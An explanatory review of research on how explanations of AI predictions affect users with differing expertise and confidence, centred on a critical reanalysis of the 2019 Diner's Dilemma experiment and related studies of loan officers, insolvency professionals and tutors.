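# Why explanations of AI predictions have less effect on users who are confident in the task

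## What an explanation of a prediction is meant to change

In many workplaces an AI system makes a prediction and a person makes the decision. In lending, for example, a model uses an applicant's income, credit history and reason for borrowing to estimate how likely the applicant is to default, and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer follows the recommendation or overrides it. According to *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), the officer keeps the final authority partly because an applicant may have unusual circumstances, such as a recent change of job, that call for an exception.

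The system can also show reasons for its prediction. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) design these explanations in the hope that people who see why a system made a prediction can better judge when to follow it and when to be sceptical.

Explanations may have less effect on people who feel they already know the task. This claim comes from a game experiment in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, where Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) found that explanations led people to take a computer adviser's advice more often only if they had described the game as new to them. However, "feeling that one knows the task" and an explanation "having an effect" can each mean several things.

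### Kinds of explanation

Suppose the system recommends refusing a loan of $10,000. A feature-importance explanation shows how strongly each fact about the applicant pushed the prediction towards refusal or approval, usually with a bar for each fact. When the input is text, designers often highlight the influential words instead. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases so that the loan officer can compare the applicant with them. A rule-based explanation gives an if-then statement that covers the case, such as "if the applicant has no credit history and wants more than a certain sum, the model predicts default." A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the recommendation, such as a smaller loan.

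Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built all four kinds of explanation for one loan-approval task and recruited 288 people online to do it. The similar cases were the three applicants in the training data closest to the current one. They generated the rules with a program that searched for the statement that covered the most applicants while matching the model's output at least 95% of the time.

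An expected-value explanation shows what each option would bring on average. Suppose the bank earns $1,500 in interest if the applicant repays and loses $6,000 on a default, and the model puts the chance of default at 25%. Approval would then lose $375 on average (0.75 × $1,500 − 0.25 × $6,000 = −$375), while refusal would bring neither a gain nor a loss. The adviser in the 2019 game gave this kind of explanation as a bar chart of expected points for each choice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) treats predicted outcomes as a separate type of explanation, because people who plan investments or medical treatment often reason from them.

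Language models can also explain a prediction with a paragraph of ordinary prose that argues for it. The paragraph can be convincing whether or not the prediction is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-4o to explain its predictions neutrally, persuasively or extremely persuasively. On their income-prediction task, GPT-4o made the same prediction in all three styles for 56 of 58 people.

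*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) would class all of these as local explanations, because each accounts for one prediction. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, including which features it weighs most, what data it learned from, and how accurate it is. Explanations also differ in timing. A feedforward explanation comes before the recommendation and shows the officer how the inputs relate, for instance that missed payments usually count for more than income. A feedback explanation comes after the recommendation and gives the reasons for it.

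Schaffer and colleagues studied what they call rational explanation, which shows the calculation or evidence behind a recommendation. The alternative is to appeal to emotion or authority ("our best officers follow this system"). The distinction is slightly less clear for written reasons, since a paragraph can both cite evidence and flatter the reader.

### What the user knows, feels and believes

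Measured expertise is knowledge of the task, as shown by a test or professional experience. Reported familiarity is how well users say they know the task. The two need to be measured separately. Schaffer and colleagues gave players an eleven-question test on the game and also asked how far they agreed with statements such as "I am familiar with abstract trust games". Cau and Spano asked people to rate their experience with loan approval from 1 to 5, which measures reported familiarity but not skill.

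Perceived expertise is similar to reported familiarity, but users rate their skill in a field, and their rating may not match their score on a test. Self-confidence is narrower still, since it is a user's belief that their own decision will be right, and it can change from one applicant to the next.

Trust here means a user's stated belief that the system is reliable. Other papers use the term differently. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, while *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) uses "perceived confidence in a system's competence". In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), "demonstrated trust" means that people rely on the system. If trust meant reliance, it would be impossible to ask whether people who trust a system follow its advice, so this report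 uses separate terms for the belief and the behaviour.

Time spent using the system is a plain count of weeks or decisions. It often goes along with skill, familiarity, confidence and trust, which is exactly why it is easy to mistake for one of them. Any two of the five can come apart:

| Pair | A case where they come apart |
|---|---|
| Measured expertise and reported familiarity | A lender of twenty years' standing ticks "some experience", with better colleagues in mind. A student who has read two articles ticks "very familiar". |
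| Measured expertise and self-confidence | A senior officer knows how often good applicants default and is unsure about most files. A trainee in the first week is certain about all of them. |
| Measured expertise and trust | Two officers get the same test score. One of them saw the system approve a fraudster last year. |
| Measured expertise and time of use | A clerk has worked with the system for five years and cannot read a balance sheet. |
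| Reported familiarity and self-confidence | An officer knows mortgages well, says so, and has no idea what to make of an applicant with seasonal income from three countries. |
| Reported familiarity and trust | A newcomer calls the task wholly unfamiliar and also distrusts the system, because of a news story. |
| Reported familiarity and time of use | A recruit from a rival bank knows lending thoroughly and opened this system for the first time today. |
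| Self-confidence and trust | An officer considers the system excellent and her own judgement better. |
| Self-confidence and time of use | After a year of seeing which overrides went wrong, an officer is less sure of his own decisions than when he began. |
| Trust and time of use | An officer has used the system daily for ten years on a manager's orders and still thinks it unreliable. |

These cases are invented, but researchers who study confident users face the same problem. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, 20 of which recruited lay people or crowd workers. They also note that researchers mostly ask participants to rate their own expertise and treat it as fixed, and that few studies follow how a person's use of advice changes over time. So a result about "experienced users"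 may well concern people who rated themselves highly during a single session.

### What the user does with the advice

Adherence is how often users' decisions match the system's advice after they have seen it. It describes behaviour, and trust predicts it only loosely. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for following advice, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also matter. For example, an officer with an hour left to get through forty files may follow a system she doubts.

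Adherence includes agreement that would have happened without the advice. If an officer would have refused the applicant anyway and the system recommends refusal, the officer adheres without having been influenced. Many experimenters therefore ask for two decisions. In the loan task of *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged each applicant without advice, then saw the advice and could revise their decision. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study a single decision made with the advice in view, because many real decisions involve no unaided first judgement and people who have made one may be reluctant to change it.

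Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines the rate of over-reliance as the share of the system's wrong recommendations that the user followed.

Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, so that the user follows the system's errors or misses problems it doesn't flag. A loan officer shows this bias by approving a loan the system wrongly favours, or by overlooking a forged payslip because no warning appeared. Complacency is checking the system less than its actual error rate warrants, usually after a run of good results. It can cause no harm for months if the system happens to make no mistakes.

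Cognitive load is the mental effort a task or display requires at a given moment. Cau and Spano measured it with a single question that asked people to rate the task from very easy to very difficult. An explanation can reduce this effort by pointing to the relevant fact, or increase it by showing eleven bars on the screen.

Situation awareness is perceiving what is going on in a task, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. For example, a loan officer with situation awareness might notice that several applicants this week worked at the same factory, realise that the factory is closing and expect late payments in the spring. Some or all of this may not appear in any single file, so an officer could decide every file correctly today and still lack situation awareness.

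### Three meanings of "effect"

An explanation can lead users to accept more advice, make better decisions, or understand the system better. People who build explanations tend to hope for all three together, and an experiment that measures only one can easily mislead.

In a hypothetical task with two options, approve or refuse, the AI is right in 60 of 100 cases. With only two options, a user who overrides a wrong recommendation always makes the correct decision. The number of correct decisions is therefore the number of right recommendations the user accepts plus the number of wrong ones the user overrides. Schoeffer and colleagues base their analysis on this sum.

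| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, user accepts | 42 | 51 |
| AI right, user overrides | 18 | 9 |
| AI wrong, user accepts | 16 | 25 |
| AI wrong, user overrides | 24 | 15 |
| Recommendations accepted | 58 | 76 |
| Correct decisions | 66 | 66 |

Acceptance rises from 58 to 76, but correct decisions stay at 66 because the user accepts nine more right recommendations and nine more wrong ones. Under-reliance falls from 30% of the right recommendations to 15%, while over-reliance rises from 40% of the wrong ones to 62.5%. A bank would consider the explanations a success if it tracked only acceptance, or conclude that they did nothing if it tracked only accuracy.

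Whether the user has become worse at telling good advice from bad depends on the measure. The user at first accepted 70% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 30 points, which then fell to 22.5. But an index from Schoeffer and colleagues, which places a result between the worst and best scores possible at a given level of acceptance, shows a slight improvement, from 0.60 to 0.625.

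Real experiments have had results similar to the invented one. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict incomes or school results with GPT-4o's help. People followed the predictions more often when these came with neutral written reasons, but their accuracy did not detectably change. Further analysis showed that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. Five years earlier, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had reported the same pattern in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in experiments with 1,626 people and an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. But in *From Text to Trust*, analysis written by a language model did not significantly change either accuracy or reliance.

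Users can also make better decisions just by accepting more of a system's advice, even if they cannot tell the good advice from the bad, as long as the system is right more often than not. Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

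Understanding is a separate outcome, and researchers often measure it by asking people whether they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations from a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding, and people whose ratings rose more also reported a larger rise in trust. A stricter test would ask them to predict what the system will do with a new applicant. Higher ratings also don't always accompany better decisions. Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than other kinds, yet counterfactuals improved their overall accuracy.

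Whether confident users seem different from others can depend on which outcome is measured. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system gave verdicts on factual claims. People who knew nothing about a claim rated explanations as more useful than no explanation, but prior knowledge made no detectable difference to how often people agreed with the AI. The experiment therefore gives some support to the 2019 claim if "effect" means rated usefulness, but none if it means acceptance of the AI's verdicts.

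### The claim as an argument

Put as premises and conclusions, the claim runs as follows.

1. An explanation has an effect only if the user attends to it and it adds something the user did not already have.
2. Confidence reduces the user's attention to the explanation, or reduces what the explanation adds.
3. So the effect of explanations shrinks as confidence rises.
4. Confidence in the system's outputs also reduces how closely the user monitors the task.
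5. So situation awareness falls.

An explanation can have an effect only if the user pays attention to it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) discusses the worry that people may not engage mentally with explanations at all, in which case their type and quality would not matter much. The explanation must also add something to what the user already knows. As *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out, a person who can already solve a problem can check the AI's answer against their own without an explanation.

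An explanation can fail to change a decision because the user ignores it or because it adds nothing to what the user already knows. One officer may never look at the bar chart, while another studies it and finds only what she had already worked out from the file. Both could accept and override the same recommendations. Making the chart more prominent might get the first officer to look at it, but would do nothing for the second.

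"Confidence" also means different things in the two arguments. In the argument about explanations, it means confidence in oneself, and depending on the study it may stand for self-confidence, reported familiarity or measured expertise. In the argument about monitoring, it means confidence in the system, or trust. The officer who thinks the system is excellent but that she is better has both kinds. A trainee who relies on the system for every file has only trust, so under these arguments we would expect him to monitor the system too little but would have no reason to expect him to ignore explanations.

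"As confidence rises" can mean that one officer is more confident than another on the same day, or that one officer's confidence grows over two years with the same system. An experiment in which people are grouped by questionnaire and observed for half an hour gives direct evidence only about differences between officers.

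## The 2019 experiment behind the claim

Schaffer and colleagues tested whether people who think they know a task will take a computer's advice, and whether showing them the reasoning behind the advice makes a difference. They used a game about splitting a restaurant bill, which had a better and a worse answer and left players free to ignore the computer's advice.

### The Diner's Dilemma

*Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems* (Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which three diners eat together day after day and split the bill equally. Each orders either a cheap dish (hotdog) or an expensive one (lobster). A diner's points for the day are the value of their own dish divided by the price they paid.

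| Co-diners who order hotdog | Points for ordering hotdog | Points for ordering lobster |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 20.00 | 24.00 |
| One | 12.00 | 17.14 |
| None | 8.57 | 13.33 |

These payoffs fit a hotdog that is worth 20 and costs 1, and a lobster that is worth 40 and costs 3, with points equal to the food's worth divided by the diner's share of the bill. If everyone orders hotdog, each diner pays 1 and gets 20 points. If only the player orders lobster, the three diners split a bill of 5, so the player pays 5/3 and gets 24 points, because the other two pay for part of the lobster.

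Lobster earns the player more points in every row, so it is the best order for anyone dining with the group only once. But if all three diners order lobster, each gets 13.33 points, whereas if all three order hotdogs, each gets 20. This makes the game a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Repeating the game changes the calculation, because co-diners can respond in later rounds to what the player orders now.

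Both co-diners were simulated. They ignored each other and played variants of tit-for-tat, copying what the human had ordered in the previous round. The experimenters added noise, so a co-diner sometimes answered a hotdog with a lobster (a betrayal) or a lobster with a hotdog (forgiveness). The player's main task was to work out how often the co-diners betrayed and forgave.

Everyone played three games of 55, 60 and 58 rounds without knowing how long each would last. In the first game, the co-diners betrayed often, so lobster was the better order. In the second, they betrayed less and forgave a little, which made hotdog better. In the third, they forgave almost everything, so a player could order lobster every day at their expense.

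### The adviser and its sum

The experimenters displayed a drawing of the Dining Guru beside the game and introduced it to players as an "AI adviser". It was a scripted program that applied one formula. It used past rounds to estimate how often the co-diners betrayed and forgave, calculated the average points each dish would bring, and recommended the dish with the higher average. A history panel on the same screen showed all the information the formula used, so a patient player could have done the calculation unaided.

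Suppose each co-diner answers a hotdog with a hotdog 90% of the time and a lobster with a hotdog 20% of the time, and treat the two co-diners as independent. A player who keeps ordering hotdog will see both co-diners order hotdog in 81% of rounds, one of them in 18% and neither in 1%. The average is

0.81 × 20 + 0.18 × 12 + 0.01 × 8.57 ≈ 18.45 points a round.

For a player who keeps ordering lobster, the shares are 4%, 32% and 64%:

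0.04 × 24 + 0.32 × 17.14 + 0.64 × 13.33 ≈ 14.98 points a round.

The advice is hotdog, by a wide margin. Now suppose an error lowers the 90% to 65% and leaves the other figure alone. The estimate for hotdog becomes

0.4225 × 20 + 0.455 × 12 + 0.1225 × 8.57 ≈ 14.96 points a round.

The estimate for lobster is now two hundredths of a point higher than the one for hotdog, so the advice switches to lobster. The co-diners are behaving exactly as before, so a player who follows the new advice from then on loses about three and a half points a round. A player who sees only the word "lobster" can't tell that the advice has become worse, but one who also sees the estimates would notice that the hotdog figure had dropped sharply since the last look and that the two dishes were now almost level.

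The explanation was a bar chart of these two averages, right above the recommendation. About half of the players got the chart, and the rest got only the recommendation.

The experimenters also varied the Guru's automation and error. The automated version updated itself, while the manual version gave no recommendation until the player had set two sliders to show how often the co-diners seemed to reciprocate hotdogs and lobsters. Some players had a Guru with no added error. For others, the program randomly shifted the estimated rates by up to 25 percentage points in either direction, the size of the error in the sum above. For the rest, it shifted them by up to 50 points, and the recommendation flipped almost every round. With two levels of explanation, two of automation and three of error, the experiment had twelve conditions, and each player was in only one.

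Schaffer and colleagues ran the Guru through the three games offline and compared its choices with the players' choices. The figures are the share of rounds in which the Guru or the players chose the better order.

| Game (better order) | Guru, no error | Guru, weak error | Guru, full error | Players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (lobster) | 92% | 75% | 63% | 70% |
| Second (hotdog) | 65% | 62% | 56% | 46% |
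| Third (lobster) | 79% | 69% | 60% | 62% |
| All three | 78% | 68% | 60% | 59% |

Players averaged 59% with an adviser available in every round, and in the second game they did worse than a coin flip. Even the worst version of the Guru did about as well as the players, so following the advice more often would have helped the average player, or at least done no harm.

### What the experimenters measured

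Schaffer and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Of the 867 people who started, 551 finished, and 529 remained after the experimenters removed those who had, for instance, marked the same value for every question. Players earned $3.00 each for about 11 minutes of training and 15 minutes of games.

Before the training, players reported their familiarity with abstract trust games, the Diner's Dilemma and the public goods game (another standard game about cooperation) by rating three statements from 1 to 7. An eleven-question test just after training measured their expertise. It covered the price and quality of each dish, and the best order against co-diners with known habits. The average score was about 8.

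To measure situation awareness, the experimenters interrupted the second game, took away the screen and asked for five percentages: how often the player had cooperated, and how often each co-diner had reciprocated a hotdog and a lobster. They measured trust last, with statements such as "I could rely on the Dining Guru."

Adherence is the measure that needs the most careful interpretation. A round counted as adherence if the player's order matched the Guru's last recommendation, and players got a recommendation only by moving the mouse over the Guru. Schaffer's (2016) doctoral dissertation, *A Quantitative Investigation into the Design Trade-offs in Decision Support Systems*, had already analysed what were evidently the same 529 people, since the ages, average scores and game results all match. It adds that players who never consulted the Guru got an adherence score of zero, and that the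 average player consulted it only about 25 times in 173 rounds.

Average adherence was 33%, though someone who picked dishes by tossing a coin would match any advice about half the time. This is most likely because many players seldom or never looked at the advice. In Schaffer's statistical model, how often players consulted the advice was by far the strongest predictor of adherence. So the adherence score reflects both whether players looked at the advice and whether they followed it, and probably reflects the first more.

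### What they found

Explanations had no overall effect on adherence. Schaffer and colleagues then divided the players into four groups by reported familiarity. In the group that reported the least familiarity, adherence was about 30% without the bar chart and about 40% with it. The researchers found no effect in the other three groups.

Players' reported familiarity with such games was also related to trust and adherence, apart from any effect of explanations. A player one standard deviation higher in familiarity reported 0.241 standard deviations more trust in the Guru but adhered to its advice 0.289 standard deviations less. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these players may have been polite, or may have thought that the Guru was good but that they were better. Measured expertise had no direct effect on trust or adherence.

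Among the quarter of players who claimed the most familiarity, those who saw the bar chart had lower situation awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what was going on in the game. The effect was small. In the full model, which explains about a tenth of the variation in awareness, the coefficient for the interaction between familiarity and explanation is −0.115. The drop was associated with claimed familiarity rather than measured expertise, whose interaction with explanation was not significant.

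The diagram of that model shows the same three coefficients (0.241, −0.289 and −0.115), but some of its standard errors don't match the significance levels marked in it. The effect of familiarity on adherence is solid, at about six times its standard error. The −0.115 is 2.5 times its standard error, which makes it significant at the usual 5% level but not at the 1% level marked in the diagram. The effect of the Guru's errors on adherence is also marked as significant at 1%, but it is −0.151 with a standard error of 0.118, which would not be significant at all. Perhaps the coefficients and the standard errors are in different units. In any case, the results about familiarity are better supported than those about automation and error.

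Explanations did change other outcomes. In the dissertation, players who saw the chart understood better how the Guru worked. They also chose the better dish more often, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but this advantage disappeared when the Guru made errors. Rodriguez and colleagues, evidently using the same players, found that the average score on a test of game knowledge rose from 73.5% after training to 77.3% after the last game. Players with a chart gained less, by nearly half a standard deviation, than players whose automated, error-free Guru gave only recommendations.

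### How much the quartiles can bear

The claim that explanations swayed only the newcomers is about a difference between groups, so the way to support it is to test whether the effect of explanations on adherence changes with familiarity. Schaffer and colleagues ran that kind of test for situation awareness. For adherence, they report a significant effect in one group and no significant effect in the other three. This is weaker evidence, because a real effect can fail to reach significance in a small group.

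The standard deviation of adherence across all players, 0.25 (25 points), gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in these results. In the least familiar group, 90 people had no explanations and 66 had them, so the 10-point rise has a standard error of about 4 points, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 points. In the most familiar group, 50 people had no explanations and 68 had them. The standard error there is nearly 5 points, so a real rise of 5 points would more likely than not have gone undetected. The data are therefore consistent with explanations having no effect on people who claim familiarity, or having about half the effect they have on newcomers.

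The source of the extra 10 points is also unclear. Players saw the Guru's information only when they moved the mouse over it. Newcomers who found the chart helpful might have consulted the Guru more often, which would have raised adherence even if the chart never changed anyone's mind about a particular order. The dissertation's model gives this some support. In it, explanations raised trust, higher trust was associated with more consultations, and more consultations were associated with higher adherence.

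Players who reported more familiarity consulted the Guru less, so they had fewer chances to see a chart. They also knew less than the other players, so the chart is unlikely to have told them only what they already knew. Inattention better explains why the chart had less effect on them. If so, the experiment may show mainly that people who don't consult an adviser aren't influenced by its explanations, however good they are.

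### Who the confident players were

The "confident" users in this experiment, meaning those who reported more familiarity with such games, tended to do worse on the test of expertise (a correlation of −0.304). They also chose the better dish slightly less often (−0.103).

Schaffer and colleagues predicted this and took it as a sign that their measure worked. They intended reported familiarity to capture illusory superiority, the belief that one is better than one is. They link this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the disputed idea that the least skilled overrate themselves the most. But the three statements are about whether players had come across certain games before, not how well they expected to play or whether they expected to beat the Guru. Someone can be familiar with chess and still expect to lose. The experiment didn't measure self-confidence, so it can't test whether familiarity is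 a sign of it.

The same results could arise without anyone feeling superior to the Guru. The statements about familiarity and trust are all worded in the same direction, so a person who tends to agree with statements will score high on both. A person who hurries will do badly on the test, consult the Guru less and lose track of the co-diners. If the same people tend to do both, they will claim familiarity and trust but know little and ignore the advice. The experimenters removed the most obvious cases but deliberately kept inattentive players, reasoning that real users are often inattentive too. The dissertation also reports that people who claimed more familiarity were readier to trust AI advisers in general, before they had played a round with this one. They may have been more trusting or more inclined to agree with statements, and the data aren't enough to determine which.

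The negative correlation makes the result harder to apply at work, where a lender with twenty years' experience is usually confident and also knows a lot about lending. Schaffer and colleagues present their finding as building on a 2006 experiment by Vicky Arnold and colleagues, but the experts in that experiment had real professional experience, so the two studies concern nearly opposite kinds of people. Schaffer and colleagues say that explanations failed with users who claimed familiarity "regardless of their actual competency level". However, they break down the effect on adherence only by familiarity, so they don't show what explanations did for players who were both familiar with the game and good at it.

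### Automation bias or something else

The cause of the drop in situation awareness is unknown. Schaffer and colleagues describe it as automation bias, but these players used the Guru's output less than anyone else, and the chart didn't detectably raise their adherence.

The effect appeared only when people who reported high familiarity also saw an explanation. Reported familiarity had no effect of its own on situation awareness when the statistical model included measured expertise. It became a significant predictor only when the researchers removed expertise from the model, presumably because people who claimed familiarity tended to know less, and people who knew less were worse at following the game.

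The authors think the most likely cause is information overload. They write that cognitive load correlated negatively with situation awareness, but they don't report the correlation. Even a strong one would prove little, since people who find a game hard tend to lose track of it with or without a bar chart. The overload account holds only if the chart raised cognitive load among the players who claimed the most familiarity. In the dissertation, explanations raised reported load only in combination with the manual Guru. People who claimed familiarity opened the Guru less often, so the chart should have burdened them less than it did others.

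The same research group has interpreted these data differently elsewhere. The dissertation recommends explanations for precisely the people who consider themselves experts, because explanations raised trust, understanding of the adviser and the share of good choices. Schaffer, Humann and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Modeling of Dynamic Human-Agent Cognition*, suggest that explanations can draw attention to flaws in a system's predictions and so reduce automation bias. These readings don't strictly contradict the 2019 one, since a chart could both help players see the Guru's mistakes and distract them from the co-diners. But the 2019 paper, read alone, is a warning about explanations, while the other two works mostly recommend them.

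Later authors have repeated the warning. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, cite the experiment as showing that explanations led more familiar users to automation bias. Their own experiment instead studied how the accuracy of explanations affects people who review videos with an AI system, so the citation adds no evidence for the 2019 result.

### Manual and automated advice

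Schaffer and colleagues hoped that players who had to work for their advice would stay more alert. Players did have higher situation awareness with the manual Guru than with the automated one, by 0.100 in the model. But players using the manual version had to estimate how often the co-diners reciprocated each dish, and four of the five questions in the awareness test were about those same rates, so some of the advantage may come from practice at the test.

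Adherence fell as errors grew with the manual Guru, but not with the automated one, because the extra effect of automation (0.173) cancelled the effect of error (−0.151). Schaffer and colleagues conclude that players with the manual version recognised the mistakes and intervened, while those with the automated version let them pass.

It is less clear whether intervening helped. The Guru with weak error still picked the better dish in 68% of rounds, compared with 59% for the players, so someone who noticed its errors and went back to their own judgement would probably have lost points. In their 2020 chapter, Schaffer and colleagues similarly observe that when players had both explanations and an error-prone Guru, the quality of their choices dropped below average, apparently because they saw the errors and stopped following an adviser that was still at least as good as they were.

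The researchers checked whether players who claimed familiarity would use the manual version more than the automated one. They found no significant effect, with a trend toward using it less. The manual version required moving two sliders, which is more work than glancing at a recommendation. The accounts differ on how it affected adherence overall. The dissertation's closing analysis reports that it raised adherence by giving people a feeling of control, while the 2020 chapter reports that it lowered adherence because people consulted the Guru less.

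In the dissertation, players who had both explanations and manual control reported more cognitive load, and the chart no longer improved their understanding of the Guru. This seems at odds with the 2019 paper's recommendation that designers offset the harm of explanations to self-confident users by requiring them to interact with the system. Supporting that recommendation would require evidence that the drop in awareness among the most familiar players was smaller with the manual Guru, but the researchers report no such comparison.

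They also suggest that appeals to emotion may be the only way to reach overconfident users. No player in the experiment received one.

### One session and one rating

Players rated their familiarity only once, before the training, so the data contain no record of anyone becoming more familiar or confident. The experimenters assigned explanations at random but could not assign familiarity, and players who rated their familiarity highly probably differed from the rest in many other ways.

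The games could have shown some change over time, since each player made 173 decisions. Schaffer and colleagues mention that players learned during the games, but left learning out of their statistical tests. Rodriguez and colleagues tested knowledge twice, but took reported familiarity from a single questionnaire. According to the 2020 chapter, the research did not examine how people's relationship with such a system develops over long periods.

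The stakes were also low. The researchers acknowledge that a bad order probably seemed to have few consequences for players, and that self-confident people might behave differently if the risk were high. They planned a follow-up with monetary rewards.

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the experiment. The dissertation, the two 2019 papers and the 2020 chapter all evidently analyse data from the same 529 people, so they count as one piece of evidence for the claim.

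The closest thing to a second test is another experiment by the same group, described in both the dissertation and the 2020 chapter. In this experiment, 526 people chose five to seven films to watch, using a film browser and a recommender system that they could ignore. Self-described film experts again scored lower than others on a test, this time about film ratings and genres, and again used the recommender less. But the dissertation reports no evidence that they chose a smaller share of their films from the recommendations, which was the measure of adherence. The experimenters varied whether people saw explanations, but their models combine explanation only with user control and system error, so they don't test whether explanations had more effect on people who didn't claim expertise.

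## What professional knowledge does to an explanation's effect

In Schaffer and colleagues' experiments, people who claimed familiarity with the task tended to know less than others, so the experiments can't show how an explanation affects someone who knows the work, such as a loan officer or a radiologist. Researchers have studied such professionals since the days of expert systems, usually by comparing them with students, junior staff or the general public.

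Comparing how often professionals and novices follow explained advice does not show how much the explanations affect each group. Suppose professionals follow a system's explained advice in 60% of cases and novices in 80%. Explanations may affect professionals less, or professionals may follow any advice less often, with or without explanations. To find out which, researchers also have to give both groups the same advice without explanations. If professionals then follow it in 45% of cases and novices in 75%, explanations add 15 percentage points for professionals and only 5 for novices, even though professionals follow the advice less often in both conditions.

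### How far professionals follow the system

An expert system applies rules that its designers collect from human specialists. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, could explain its advice, and designers came to assume that all expert systems should. According to *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, designers had no theory to justify users' reliance on these explanations.

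Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, compared 18 financial analysts with 27 business students who had studied accounting. The analysts regularly made commercial loan decisions and had an average of 13 years' experience. Everyone assessed a loan application from an invented company by rating six things from 1 to 10, such as its liquidity and the quality of its management. They did this first alone, then in groups of three with help from a system called FINALYZER.

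FINALYZER reproduced the reasoning of six senior analysts, and the ratings those six agreed on were the reference. A group's distance from the reference was the sum of its differences on the six questions, so a group one point off on each would score 6.

The analysts' and students' individual ratings were about equally far from the reference. The analysts' groups then came 1.7 points closer, ending 6.8 points away on average, while the students' groups came 4.3 points closer, ending 4.9 points away. The students also rated the system as more useful.

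Nah and Benbasat conclude that the system's analyses and explanations support novices better than experts. But every group had the explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment how far the analysts would have moved if FINALYZER had given its conclusions without reasons. Nah and Benbasat also cite two older results, by Peterson (1988) and by Lamberti and Wallace (1990). As they describe them, both found that less skilled or less experienced users improved more with a system than skilled ones did. These results also concern the system as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of explanations.

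It is also unclear whether the analysts were wrong to resist. The reference was the opinion of six people, and the company was invented, so there was no repayment or default to check that opinion against. One analyst objected to FINALYZER's conclusion that Canacom was accepting lower asset turnover in return for a higher profit margin. The analyst said the margin might have come from a better computer and the low turnover from bad management. This analyst had evidently read the reasoning and found a gap in it, but the objection counts as a failure to persuade on a distance score.

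The analysts also resisted each other. When everyone gave individual ratings again after the discussion, the analysts' ratings differed from what their own group had agreed by a total of 9.7 points, against 4.9 for the students. Nah and Benbasat attribute this to "ego-involvement": specialists feel challenged by a different opinion and use their knowledge to defend their own. If that is right, the cause is closer to self-confidence than to knowledge. The analysts had more knowledge than the students and also rated their own skill much higher.

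In 2006, Arnold, Herbert and colleagues reported a rather different result in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*. They asked 146 insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers and 82 less senior, to make a complex judgement using a working expert system. The system offered feedforward explanations while users entered the facts of the case, feedback explanations after it made its recommendation, and definitions of terms.

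Users were more likely to follow the recommendation when explanations were available. Junior staff used feedforward explanations more than senior staff did, and senior staff used feedback explanations more. Senior staff who used feedback explanations adhered more to the recommendation, and their adherence rose with the number of these explanations they used.

This result conflicts with the simple claim that explanations have less effect on people who know the work, even though Schaffer and colleagues (2019) build on it.

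People chose which explanations to open, which complicates the result for partners. A partner who already leans towards the recommendation may read the reasons for reassurance, while one who thinks it absurd may not open them. Adherence would then rise with use even if the explanations persuaded nobody. The finding about the availability of explanations is less open to this objection, but it covers senior and junior staff together. The result for partners also doesn't show whether they made better decisions.

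The "novices" here also worked in insolvency, so the knowledge gap was probably much smaller than between a partner and a member of the public.

### Tutors and non-tutors

A more recent experiment has the four groups needed for a proper comparison. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a research recruitment website, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise mentions the student's effort on something specific, unlike "good job". Everyone completed a short training module and then judged 20 responses under each of five conditions. In one condition they worked alone. In the other four they saw a verdict from the language model GPT-4 by itself, with written reasons, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both reasons and highlights. The experimenters chose the responses so that GPT-4 was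 right on 16 out of 20.

The table gives the share of judgements that matched GPT-4's verdict. In the first column, people hadn't seen the verdict, so any match means they reached it independently.

| | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, AI right | 74.9% | 79.4% | 84.4% |
| Non-tutors, AI right | 77.7% | 86.6% | 88.5% |
| Tutors, AI wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
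| Non-tutors, AI wrong | 53.6% | 75.5% | 79.7% |

The bare verdict affected the non-tutors more than the tutors. It raised the non-tutors' agreement by 9 points when GPT-4 was right and 22 points when it was wrong, compared with about 5 and 14 points for the tutors. Adding written reasons affected the tutors more, raising their agreement by another 5 points when GPT-4 was right and 9 points when it was wrong, compared with about 2 and 4 points for the non-tutors. Over all 20 judgements, the reasons raised adherence from about 77% to 83% among the tutors and from about 84% to 87% among the non-tutors.

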